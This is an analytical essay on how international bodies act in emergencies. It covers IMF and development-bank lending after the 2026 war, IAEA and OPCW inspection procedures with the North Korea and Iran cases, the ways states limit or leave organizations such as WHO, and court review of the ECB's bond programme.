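The war that began on 28 February 2026 raised the price of oil, gas and fertilizer for countries that had no part in it. Geo News' *IMF's Georgieva expects war to trigger demand for up to $50bn* (2026) reports that on 9 April Georgieva said she expected the war to create $20 billion to $50 billion of new demand for IMF support. A week later she estimated that this demand would come from at least a dozen countries, and The Nation (Thailand)'s *IMF* (2026) notes that the estimate could include additions to some of the IMF's 39 existing programmes.

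Reuters' *27 countries seek crisis relief funds from World Bank since Iran war* (2026) reported that 27 countries had sought quick access to money from existing World Bank programmes, but its sources said the IMF had received few requests by late May. The IMF helped mostly by changing loans it had already made. In June, Space War's *IMF boosting financial support for four African nations over war impact* reported that staff would propose paying Ethiopia $200 million early and that The Gambia had asked for a 20 per cent increase in its $172 million programme. Burkina Faso was also to get more money or get it sooner, and talks on a new programme for Malawi were under way. Changing an existing programme is a reasonable way to act fast, because staff already know the country and the Board has approved its policies, but it doesn't help countries that have no programme.

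The campaign group Bretton Woods Project's *Bretton Woods Observer Summer 2026* (2026) claims that there was "no emergency response" from either institution. That goes too far, given the loans to African countries. The *Observer* also links the institutions' muted reaction to the United States, a party to the war, being their largest shareholder. This is plausible but unproven, since the Board cannot approve loans that nobody requests, and governments may not have applied because they already owed too much. Most of the higher borrowing limits of 2020 had also lapsed, as the IMF's *Review of the Cumulative Access Limits Under the Rapid Credit Facility* records. Lawder's *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026) reports that in October the IMF's steering committee of ministers called for more support to countries short of cash, but Reuters' *IMF-World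 Bank meetings leave developing nations short of fresh answers* (2026) found no new initiatives at the end of the meetings.

Development banks, which mainly finance long-term projects, meanwhile did more of the emergency work. On 1 April the Asian Development Bank announced a new option that lets governments quickly redirect money from existing loans, according to Manila Bulletin's *Global lenders rush funds as war jolts markets* (2026). The World Bank already had a similar Rapid Response Option, which lets a country use up to 10 per cent of the undrawn money in its project loans. The Center for Global Development's *IFI Emergency Finance* (2026) reports that 62 countries had access to this option by early September and that 52 had credit lines they could draw on in a crisis. It describes the development banks as becoming the first responders.

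These instruments are fast because most of the approval comes before the emergency. The World Bank's board agrees on the loan and its terms in advance, so when a crisis comes the country only has to request the money, and management doesn't have to write a new programme for directors to read in two days. But the board gives up much of its chance to judge the particular emergency, and the country may gain less than it seems to. Redirected money is no longer available for the road or school it was meant to fund, and the crisis credit lines count against the total that the bank is willing to lend to the country.

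The IMF can also approve credit in advance, and such arrangements made up $98 billion of the $160 billion it committed in response to the pandemic. They went to a small number of countries, because the main credit line of this kind is open only to members with very strong economies and policies. A poorer country that needs money within days usually has to request a loan, negotiate it with IMF staff and get the Managing Director's recommendation before the Board's 48 hours can begin.

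## An inspectorate that finds facts and leaves judgment to states: the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors

The staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Like the IMF's staff, they prepare matters for a board of governments, but they supply facts instead of a proposal. They choose which places to inspect and can often arrive at a day's notice or less. The board decides how to respond to a government that cheats or shuts them out, and it has to turn to the UN Security Council for sanctions. States have delegated the fact-finding, which shortens recognition time, but kept most of the decisions that follow.

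Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records, measure and sample the material, and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. They call an unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, they may have to measure everything again and may never find out what happened during the gap.

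### Who finds and who judges

A Director General heads the IAEA's staff, known as the secretariat, for a four-year term. Under the agency's Statute, he is subject to the control of the Board of Governors but may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency. The Board's 35 member governments can therefore direct him only collectively.

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it must call on the country to remedy the breach at once and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process "clear, straightforward,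 and automatic" in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" for every step. But the Statute sets no deadline for the Board's finding or its report.

Article 19 of the agency's standard agreement with each country gives the Board another ground for a report. It allows, but does not require, the Board to report a country if the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that anyone tried to build a bomb, and a government cannot protect itself merely by hiding the evidence.

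Mistakes in countries' reports are common and mostly innocent, so someone has to decide when a failure is serious enough to count as non-compliance. That decision is better kept away from the inspectors, because it can lead to sanctions or war, and they need the same government to let them back in. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

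### Notice periods and special inspections

The secretariat plans routine inspections without asking the Board. Under the standard agreement it gives a week's notice of most of them, and 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It may also carry out some without notice. However, routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in places that the country has declared, so their inspections are of little use for finding a secret plant.

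The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that many countries have accepted, was meant to reduce this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors can ask to see any location they specify, even outside declared sites, with 24 hours' notice. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), they need to give only two hours' notice for any place on a nuclear site if they combine the request with certain other inspections there. In exceptional circumstances they may give even less. Countries can decline to join the Protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

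The standard agreement also provides for special inspections. If the agency considers a country's information inadequate, it may ask for more information or access to additional places. The two sides must consult at once, but the inspectors can enter an additional place only with the country's agreement. If the country refuses, the Board may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to grant it without delay. The country is then legally required to let the inspectors in, but they have no means of forcing entry if it still refuses.

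### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea was the first country where the agency requested a special inspection at an undeclared site. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the correspondence, so readers can follow the procedure almost day by day.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. In May the country declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 from the used fuel of a small reactor at Nyongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste supposedly left by that operation, and by July they could see that the samples didn't match. Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match", so there should be two more somewhere. The laboratory results suggested that North Korea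 had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but they could not show whether the missing amount was a few grams or several kilograms, according to Blix's briefing, published by the IAEA (1993).

The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix put the waste from each kilogram at about 200 cubic metres. Satellite pictures from another government showed two possible waste sites at Nyongbyon. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September, when their hosts said it had a single storey. Older pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now concealed. At the other, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it.

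Blix began with an informal request, which he thought would be easier for North Korea to accept. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, he asked to see both places under a standing invitation from the country's atomic energy minister. After ten weeks of meetings and cables produced nothing, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

The Board took 16 days to support Blix. After looking at the satellite pictures in a closed meeting, it agreed without a vote on 25 February that access was essential and urgent, and asked him to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea refused to receive inspectors, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied that withdrawal took three months and that the agreement stayed in force until then. He offered to discuss how to protect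 military secrets during an inspection, and warned that he would otherwise have to report non-compliance on 31 March. He did so, and the Board referred the matter to the Security Council the next day, 51 days after the formal request.

North Korea accused the secretariat of joining an American plot. Its minister wrote that Blix had relied on intelligence fabricated by a hostile country and had taken the inconsistencies to the Board before the two sides had finished discussing them. Blix called the charges unfair. He argued that the doubts had come from the agency's own samples and that his staff could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. He also said that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection. On 18 March the Board expressed full confidence in his impartiality.

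Blix had the stronger argument, because North Korea had itself presented the material that exposed it. The inspectors used the foreign intelligence only to decide where to look next. But this made the agency depend on one of North Korea's enemies just when it was asking to enter military sites, which gave North Korea, which wanted to refuse, a plausible excuse.

The line between finding and judging was also less clear than the Statute suggests. Besides describing the refusal, Blix told the Board that North Korea "continues to be in non-compliance" and listed the articles it was breaking. The Board adopted his conclusion a day later. It could have rejected it, but that would have been hard when it had just declared its full confidence in him.

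The Security Council took almost six more weeks, until 11 May, to call on North Korea to comply, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), and it imposed no sanctions. A later United Nations note (1993) records that in September Blix was still trying to agree on an agenda for further talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after negotiating with the United States, but the inspectors never got their samples from the two sites. North Korea finally left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

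Even so, the inspectors had done their own part quickly. They noticed the discrepancy within about two months of their first visit, in a country that had kept outsiders away from its nuclear plants for years. Most of the remaining time went on trying to persuade an unwilling government.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several places. Nineteen members voted in favour. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran called the resolution political and announced that it would open a new enrichment site.

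Israel attacked Iran the next day. The chronology below draws mainly on the Director General's November 2026 report, in the Persian translation that Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs nuclear sites, and the United States strikes three of them on 22 June. The agency stops its inspections and withdraws its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety |
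| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancels the Cairo agreement |
| 29 January 2026 | The agency warns Iran that without information and access it will be unable to rule out diversion |
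| 28 February 2026 | A new war begins, in which the United States and Israel again attack nuclear sites |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | Grossi reports that the agency cannot conclude that there has been no diversion |

Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites about 18 months earlier.

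The secretariat has tried most of its options for dealing with a country that refuses access. Grossi contested the Iranian law, pointing out that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. He also negotiated the Cairo agreement, which had some effect. On 19 November 2025, he told the Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). His staff can also monitor Iran by satellite, though they cannot measure uranium that way. In October 2026, he reported no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

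The Board then made his work harder. Its resolution of 20 November prompted Iran to cancel the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Western governments could argue, perhaps rightly, that the agreement was worth little because Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites, where the most sensitive uranium probably was. Still, the inspectors lost their existing access because of a decision they did not make. Separating fact-finding from judgment protects inspectors only if the inspected government also respects that separation.

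By September 2026 the inspectors could visit only the power station at Bushehr. FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, attributes this exception to Russia's insistence. Russia built the plant, so it has more influence there than the agency does. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Grossi no longer asks for full access at once. In his report of 13 November he suggested "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation.

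The war makes this a harder case to judge than North Korea. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it also has reason to fear that revealing where its uranium is could help someone bomb it again. The agency cannot remove that fear, because it has no control over the governments that did the bombing.

### Fifteen months from finding to referral

In 1993 the Board found non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council in the same resolution. With Iran, the Board took almost 15 months to make the referral. This required a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline, so a majority can decide when to do it.

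Governments had some reasons to delay a referral. They could use the threat of one in negotiations. They could also get Security Council sanctions without it, since the Council had restored its earlier sanctions on Iran in September 2025 under a procedure that a permanent member could not veto. Kitsell (2025), the British ambassador in Vienna, mentioned this when she introduced the resolution of November 2025.

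The referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). No country has a veto on the Board, but the Board can only pass the case to the Security Council, where five countries have one. Two of them, Russia and China, voted against the referral, so new measures seem unlikely to follow.

### Facts as political acts

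The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna called the referral another "political resolution" and that Tehran rejected its legal basis. Iranian officials had made the more serious claim in June 2025 that a biased report by Grossi had given Israel a pretext to attack.

A few days after the attacks began, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. He has also told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the agency's Statute. The Western governments that sponsored the resolutions praised the agency's professionalism and independence. Kitsell did so in November 2025, before presenting the resolution that led to the end of the agency's Cairo agreement.

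The evidence that Grossi's report caused the attack is weak, since Israel must have planned such a large operation well before he circulated it. But his critics have a point about the report's origin, because the Board had asked him in November 2024 for a comprehensive account of Iran's record, and the governments behind that request expected to use it. States can choose which facts an inspectorate collects and when it presents them, even if they never change the contents.

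The secretariat can't avoid this by keeping quiet. A Director General who held back an accurate report because one government might use it to justify a war would be making a much larger political decision than one who published it on time. He can, however, write carefully about what his inspectors don't know. The November 2026 report seems to have succeeded, since Tabnak, an Iranian news site, told its readers that the report did not prove that Iran had diverted anything to weapons. Other readers may still treat "cannot rule out" as an accusation.

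### The challenge inspection

The states that wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, tried to make it harder for governments to block inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under Article IX of the convention, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to help clarify the matter. The member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in the other country, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

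The OPCW's Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request for it. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. The decision requires a three-quarters majority, compared with two-thirds for other matters of substance, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

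If an inspection needed approval by the usual two-thirds majority, the accuser would have to find 28 votes, and 14 abstentions would be enough to prevent it. Under the actual rule, opponents need 31 votes to stop an inspection, so 11 abstentions are enough to let it go ahead. This favours inspection, because many governments would rather not take sides between an accuser and an accused, especially if both are powerful. The deadline also makes an inspection harder to block, because 31 governments would have to study the request and send instructions within half a day.

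This objection window also causes less delay than the 24-hour window for bank resolution, during which the Single Resolution Board's decision has no effect, because the OPCW's staff prepare the inspection while the Council considers whether to stop it. This is sensible when a wrongdoer could use a delay to move equipment or clean up traces. Some unjustified inspections would go ahead as a result, but the Convention limits the harm they can do. The accused government may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, though a violator could also use that time to hide evidence.

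The OPCW's inspectors cannot start the process themselves, so its Director-General has less power here than the head of the IAEA, who can request a special inspection on his own judgment. The inspectors report only facts, and the Council then considers whether the country has broken the Convention.

No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The secretariat keeps preparing for one, and a July 2025 Council document still lists a report on its readiness (OPCW, 2025). Members have repeatedly accused each other of violations, but a state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information. It will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and it may face a retaliatory inspection of its own laboratories. The threat of inspection may deter cheating so well that no state needs to request one, but states would also make no requests if they thought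 the procedure was useless.

So nobody knows whether the OPCW's Council would let an inspection of a powerful member proceed, or whether that member would admit the team. North Korea's case suggests that getting the team admitted would be harder. The IAEA's Board took 16 days to back Blix's request. A rule like the OPCW's would have saved nearly all of that time, but North Korea could still have refused to let the inspectors in.

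## How states write, limit and withdraw the mandate

Governments usually control a delegate by wording the goal narrowly, choosing a person they trust, limiting the money, demanding reports, putting an end date on a power, or amending the mandate. Most of these methods work before an emergency or between emergencies, and they are gentler than keeping inspectors out, as North Korea did in 1993. A government that has lost patience can also refuse a new rule or leave the organization. The United States did both with the World Health Organization in 2025 and 2026.

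### Controls between emergencies

The EU treaties require the European Central Bank to keep prices stable but don't define price stability, so the Governing Council chose its own definition, which is now inflation of 2 per cent over the medium term. The Single Resolution Board must find that a bank meets every condition on a legal list before placing it in resolution. A vague goal leaves a delegate free to deal with a crisis nobody foresaw, but also makes it hard to show that the delegate has exceeded its mandate. This is partly why members of the Governing Council could argue for years about whether their mandate allowed them to buy government bonds.

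Governments have more influence over delegates who hope for another term. Members of the ECB's Executive Board cannot serve a second term, so they have little reason to please governments. National governors, who hold most of the seats on the ECB's Governing Council, can serve again in many countries. The heads of WHO, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency can also serve again, but they need the support of governments whose outbreaks, debts and reactors they deal with. It is hard to tell how often this affects a decision. WHO's director-general, Tedros, first declared an emergency without his committee's support in July 2022, over monkeypox, two months after winning his second and last term. No longer needing re-election may have made him more willing to do so, although the politics of monkeypox were also easier than those of COVID-19.

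Withholding money is the quickest control, because a government can do it alone. It doesn't work against the ECB, which earns its own income, or against the Single Resolution Board, which is funded by banks. WHO is much more exposed, because members owe it fixed dues but most of its income is voluntary, and donors can stop giving. According to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*, member states approved another increase in the dues in May 2025, which should make WHO a little less dependent on individual donors.

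A spending ceiling is milder than a budget cut. The delegate can act at once below the ceiling but needs approval to spend more. The ceiling constrains the delegate only if someone else sets it. The IMF's Executive Board limits how much management can offer a country in a rapid loan, whereas the ECB's Governing Council sets its own ceilings and can raise them.

If a power has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must find a majority, rather than those who want to remove it. The IMF's pandemic procedures lasted three months at a time, and WHO's temporary recommendations also lapse after three months. Both are extra measures for one emergency. Expiry dates probably suit additional powers better than permanent ones, because an official whose basic powers lapsed every few months would have to keep influential governments content during a crisis.

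Governments need reports to know when to use their other controls, though reports alone don't restrain anyone. The reports also have to arrive in time to act on. IMF management briefs the executive directors while it is still negotiating a loan, but WHO's assembly of member states meets once a year, so an outbreak may be over before it meets.

### Who can change the mandate

| Organization | Who appoints the delegate | Who can change the mandate | Who holds the money | Does the power expire? |
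|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | EU leaders choose the Executive Board by qualified majority; each euro country appoints its governor | For the goal, all 27 EU countries must agree and ratify; for some operating rules, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | The ECB and the national central banks | No |
| WHO | The World Health Assembly, on the Executive Board's nomination | For the health regulations, a simple majority of the Assembly, though any state may refuse; for the constitution, two-thirds of the Assembly and then of all members | Member states and voluntary donors | No, but temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed |
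| Single Resolution Board | The Council of the EU, on the Commission's proposal and with the European Parliament's approval | The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, on the Commission's proposal | The Board, from a fund that banks pay into | No |
| IMF | The Executive Board, by a majority of votes cast | For the founding treaty, three-fifths of members with 85 per cent of the votes; for lending rules, usually a majority of votes cast in the Board | Member governments, through their quotas | No, but the pandemic procedures did |
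| IAEA | The Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval | For the Statute, two-thirds of the General Conference and then of all members; for a country's safeguards agreement, only with that country's consent | Member states | No, but a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice |

A threat to change a mandate has little effect if the mandate is hard to change. A finance minister who wants the ECB to have a different goal needs 26 other countries to agree, so the ECB can safely ignore the demand. But mistakes and outdated rules are just as hard to change. In May 1998 WHO's members voted for a small change, enlarging the Executive Board from 32 seats to 34. The United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution* records that the change took effect in September 2005, more than seven years later, because two-thirds of the members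 had to accept it individually.

The IMF's lending rules have the opposite weakness of being too easy to change. A majority of the Board can amend them in an afternoon, as it did in May 2010 to make an exception for Greece. Every difficult case therefore becomes an occasion to ask for another exception. Easy amendment also didn't guarantee a quick correction, since the exception lasted until January 2016.

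The Single Resolution Board falls between these two. The latest reform, which the Commission proposed in April 2023, took effect in March 2026. That pace is too slow for a government to rewrite the rules while a bank is failing, but quick enough for lawmakers to learn from earlier failures.

States can soften the trade-off by making the goal harder to change than the operating rules. The EU treaties partly do this. Changing the ECB's goal requires unanimity, but ordinary legislation can amend several articles of its statute, including the one on buying and selling bonds in the market. States could also bar amendments from applying to cases already under way. Such a rule would have stopped the IMF's Board from making the exception in time for Greece, but a majority that feared a financial panic would probably have repealed it too, so the rule would have to be harder to change than the ones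 it protects.

### When political conflict leads to de-delegation

Governments complain about independent bodies far more often than they take away those bodies' powers. Thatcher and colleagues define de-delegation as changing the formal terms of delegation by abolishing a body, reducing its powers or adding controls over it. A state that leaves an organization de-delegates only for itself, and the body continues to act for the other members. Thatcher and colleagues do not count making full use of existing controls, such as cutting a budget or refusing to appoint anyone, but they call it "de facto de-delegation" when it stops a body from working.

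They also distinguish disliking a decision from attacking the body's right to make it. For example, a politician can want lower interest rates and still want an independent central bank. They call a body politicized only when officials with some power to curb it publicly challenge its legitimacy for a sustained period.

Their conclusions rest on six studies of bodies that had faced strong criticism, where de-delegation seemed most likely. The studies cover the World Trade Organization (WTO), the ECB, regional human rights courts, central banks in Latin America, national regulators in the five largest European countries, and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The WTO and the human rights courts faced the strongest attacks. One cause was the arrival of leaders hostile to earlier arrangements, such as Donald Trump, Hugo Chávez and Robert Mugabe. Success could also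 draw criticism, because courts that decided more cases and a central bank that bought more bonds affected more people. Some energy regulators, by contrast, drew criticism for failing to bring prices down.

Governments took back delegated powers more often within countries than at the international level, but usually only in small ways or temporarily. European governments took back some powers over energy and other prices, often to avoid unpopular increases, and later returned many of them. They merged some regulators but abolished none outright. Latin American governments made several central banks help finance budget deficits, while many other governments made their central banks more independent. At the international level, governments abandoned or quickly reversed most plans to weaken the human rights courts. Several European governments disliked the Basel Committee's standards and did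 not fully apply them, but none tried to reduce the committee's powers.

The simplest explanation for the survival of these bodies is that they are useful, and politicians draw back when they see what they would lose. Thatcher and colleagues think this is insufficient, because a politician may gain votes by attacking a body even when the country loses by it. They give more weight to the rules, since one satisfied government can protect a body where every state must agree to a change. Allies matter too, and the European Commission defended both the Basel Committee and the national regulators. Politicians often have easier options than formal change. Zimbabwe under Mugabe paralysed a southern African regional court by refusing to appoint judges, which led to the court's suspension and then to a new protocol.

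The amendment rules can't explain everything, since a national parliament can usually rewrite a regulator's powers by simple majority, although EU law limits this in Europe. They may still affect the kind of conflict that follows. The international reversals were rarer than the national ones but sometimes more sweeping. A government that cannot get a mandate narrowed may instead paralyse the body or leave it. None of the six studies covers a health or security agency, so they are only indirect evidence about emergency powers.

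### Refusing the amended health regulations

Amendments to WHO's health regulations bind any government that does not object by a deadline. WHO notified governments of the latest amendments on 19 September 2024, and each had ten months to reject them or enter a reservation, according to UK Parliament. The United Kingdom let all of them take effect. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Otherwise, the amendments would have bound it regardless of its withdrawal from WHO, according to the US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

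Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the changes "risk unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, so HHS was wrong to add that WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions around the world. A more defensible objection is that even non-binding advice can create pressure, and that an elected government may not want to explain to an unelected official why it ignored him. Tedros said he regretted the US decision. The United States had started the negotiations by proposing amendments in January 2022, under the previous president.

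The US refusal did little harm to the other states, because the amendments took effect for them anyway. The United States presumably remains under the 2005 text. This procedure protects a reluctant government without letting it stop the others, but it also gives that government little leverage to get a better text. If amending the regulations had required unanimity, as changing the ECB's goal does, the United States could have demanded changes or blocked the whole package.

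### Leaving WHO

Leaving was legally harder, because WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for WHO's current fiscal year. The first Trump administration gave notice in July 2020. The United States retracted it on 20 January 2021, the day President Biden took office, in a letter reproduced in the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2021). The notice period was long enough for voters to change the government before the exit took effect.

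Trump ordered a second withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the withdrawal was to take effect on 22 January 2026. In the meantime, the United States stopped funding WHO and recalled its staff. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, failure to adopt urgent reforms and lack of independence from member states' political influence. Trump had also complained of "unfairly onerous payments", DW reports. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, Rubio and Kennedy accused WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives, and said the United States would work directly with other countries instead.

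WHO (2026) replied that the American decision to leave "makes both the United States and the world less safe". The American complaint has some basis, since Tedros could have declared an emergency a week earlier than he did in January 2020. But a government that is worried about other members' influence over WHO loses its own influence when it leaves.

WHO lost a major source of money when the United States withdrew. Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions* puts the American contribution for 2024 and 2025 at nearly $1 billion. Just over a quarter of that was compulsory dues, and the United States could have stopped giving the rest without leaving. According to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), WHO cut its base budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34.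 It also lost about a quarter of its staff. Other donors had reduced their contributions too, so the American exit does not account for the whole cut.

The United States and WHO still disagree about whether the country has left. WHO says the United States has not met the condition that Congress set in 1948, because it paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. The Associated Press article *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* puts the debt at more than $133 million, which appears to be one year's dues, while later reports give $260 million to $280 million. An American official told the Associated Press that the country had no obligation to pay before leaving. That claim is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 1948 resolution, even if its phrase "current fiscal year" covers only the latest dues.

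In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed without debate to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its debt remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, told the site that WHO considers the United States a member until it pays, which implies that payment would complete its withdrawal.

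Argentina also gave notice, but it had never reserved a right to leave. It relied on the general law of treaties, which in some circumstances allows withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that Tedros advised against accepting the notice as effective, but the Executive Board did not follow his advice. On 22 May 2026 the full Assembly compromised by taking note of the letter without recognizing the departure (Sassmannshausen 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*). WHO had responded in much the same way when seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. When they came back, they made a "token payment" for the years they had missed, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter*.

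Refusing to recognize an exit makes it easier for a later government to return, but it doesn't bring back the money or the staff. The refusal may also weaken the threat of leaving, since a government that expects an easy return risks less by leaving.

By late 2026 the United States had shown no sign of returning to WHO. In October only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against a UN declaration supporting the amended regulations and the pandemic treaty, according to *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* in the newsletter The Gold Report. The US delegates also objected to passages on reproductive health and gender, so its vote was not only about WHO.

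The US withdrawal has reduced WHO's resources much more than its formal powers. The Director-General can still declare an emergency, as Tedros did for Ebola in May 2026. China has become the largest payer of compulsory dues, though its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised another $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later there was no record of any specific payment. China has also nominated Song Li to succeed Tedros, whose term ends in August 2027. The Assembly is due to choose the next Director-General in May 2027, the same month the United States stands to lose its vote.

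## Review after the decision by courts, evaluators and parliaments

Governments seldom take back a delegate's powers, so people who object to one of its decisions usually have to seek a review afterwards. A court can annul the decision, order compensation or require better reasons. Evaluators can recommend changes, and members of parliament can question the officials responsible. Evaluators and members of parliament usually cannot overturn the decision, but they can damage an official's reputation, which matters if the official hopes for another term.

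By the time courts, evaluators or parliaments review a decision, it has usually taken effect. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed one appeal over Banco Popular more than seven years after Santander had bought the bank, when an annulment could hardly have returned it to its former shareholders. Compensation is more practical, but EU courts award it only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. In 2015, more than 200 mostly Italian holders of Greek bonds lost a suit for over €12 million against the European Central Bank, whose own holdings Greece had spared when it restructured its debt in 2012.

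### Gauweiler and Weiss

A private person can rarely challenge an EU act directly unless it singles that person out, and a bond-buying programme affects nearly everyone. Opponents of the ECB therefore went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. They argued that the ECB, by exceeding its powers, made their vote for the German parliament meaningless, and that the German government and parliament had a duty to oppose it. In January 2014 the German court asked the Court of Justice to interpret EU law for the first time. Its questions concerned the Outright Monetary Transactions of 2012, the ECB's promise to buy the bonds of countries that had accepted a reform programme.

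On 16 June 2015, in *Gauweiler and Others*, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the ECB's promise to buy bonds. The judges first asked whether the programme was monetary policy. The treaties don't define the term, so the judges looked mainly at the programme's purpose and also at its means. The ECB wanted its interest rates to reach borrowers in every euro country, which is a monetary aim, and its statute lets it trade bonds in the market. The programme might also help to hold the euro area together, which is a matter for governments, but the Court treated this as an indirect effect that did not change its conclusion.

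The programme also had to be proportionate, meaning that it had to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and do no more harm than good. Because such programmes depend on forecasts and technical choices, the Court allowed the ECB "a broad discretion" and looked only for manifest errors. Disagreement among economists did not amount to one, since monetary policy is usually controversial. In return, the ECB had to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. The ECB had not yet adopted a formal legal act, and the Court required little explanation, accepting a press release and some drafts as sufficient.

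The remaining question was whether the programme broke the ban on financing governments. The ECB may buy government bonds from investors, but not if investors can be certain in advance that it will. The ECB told the Court that it would wait for a minimum period after a government issued a bond before buying it, and would not announce purchases or their volume beforehand. The judges relied on these assurances and on the narrow range of bonds that the programme covered.

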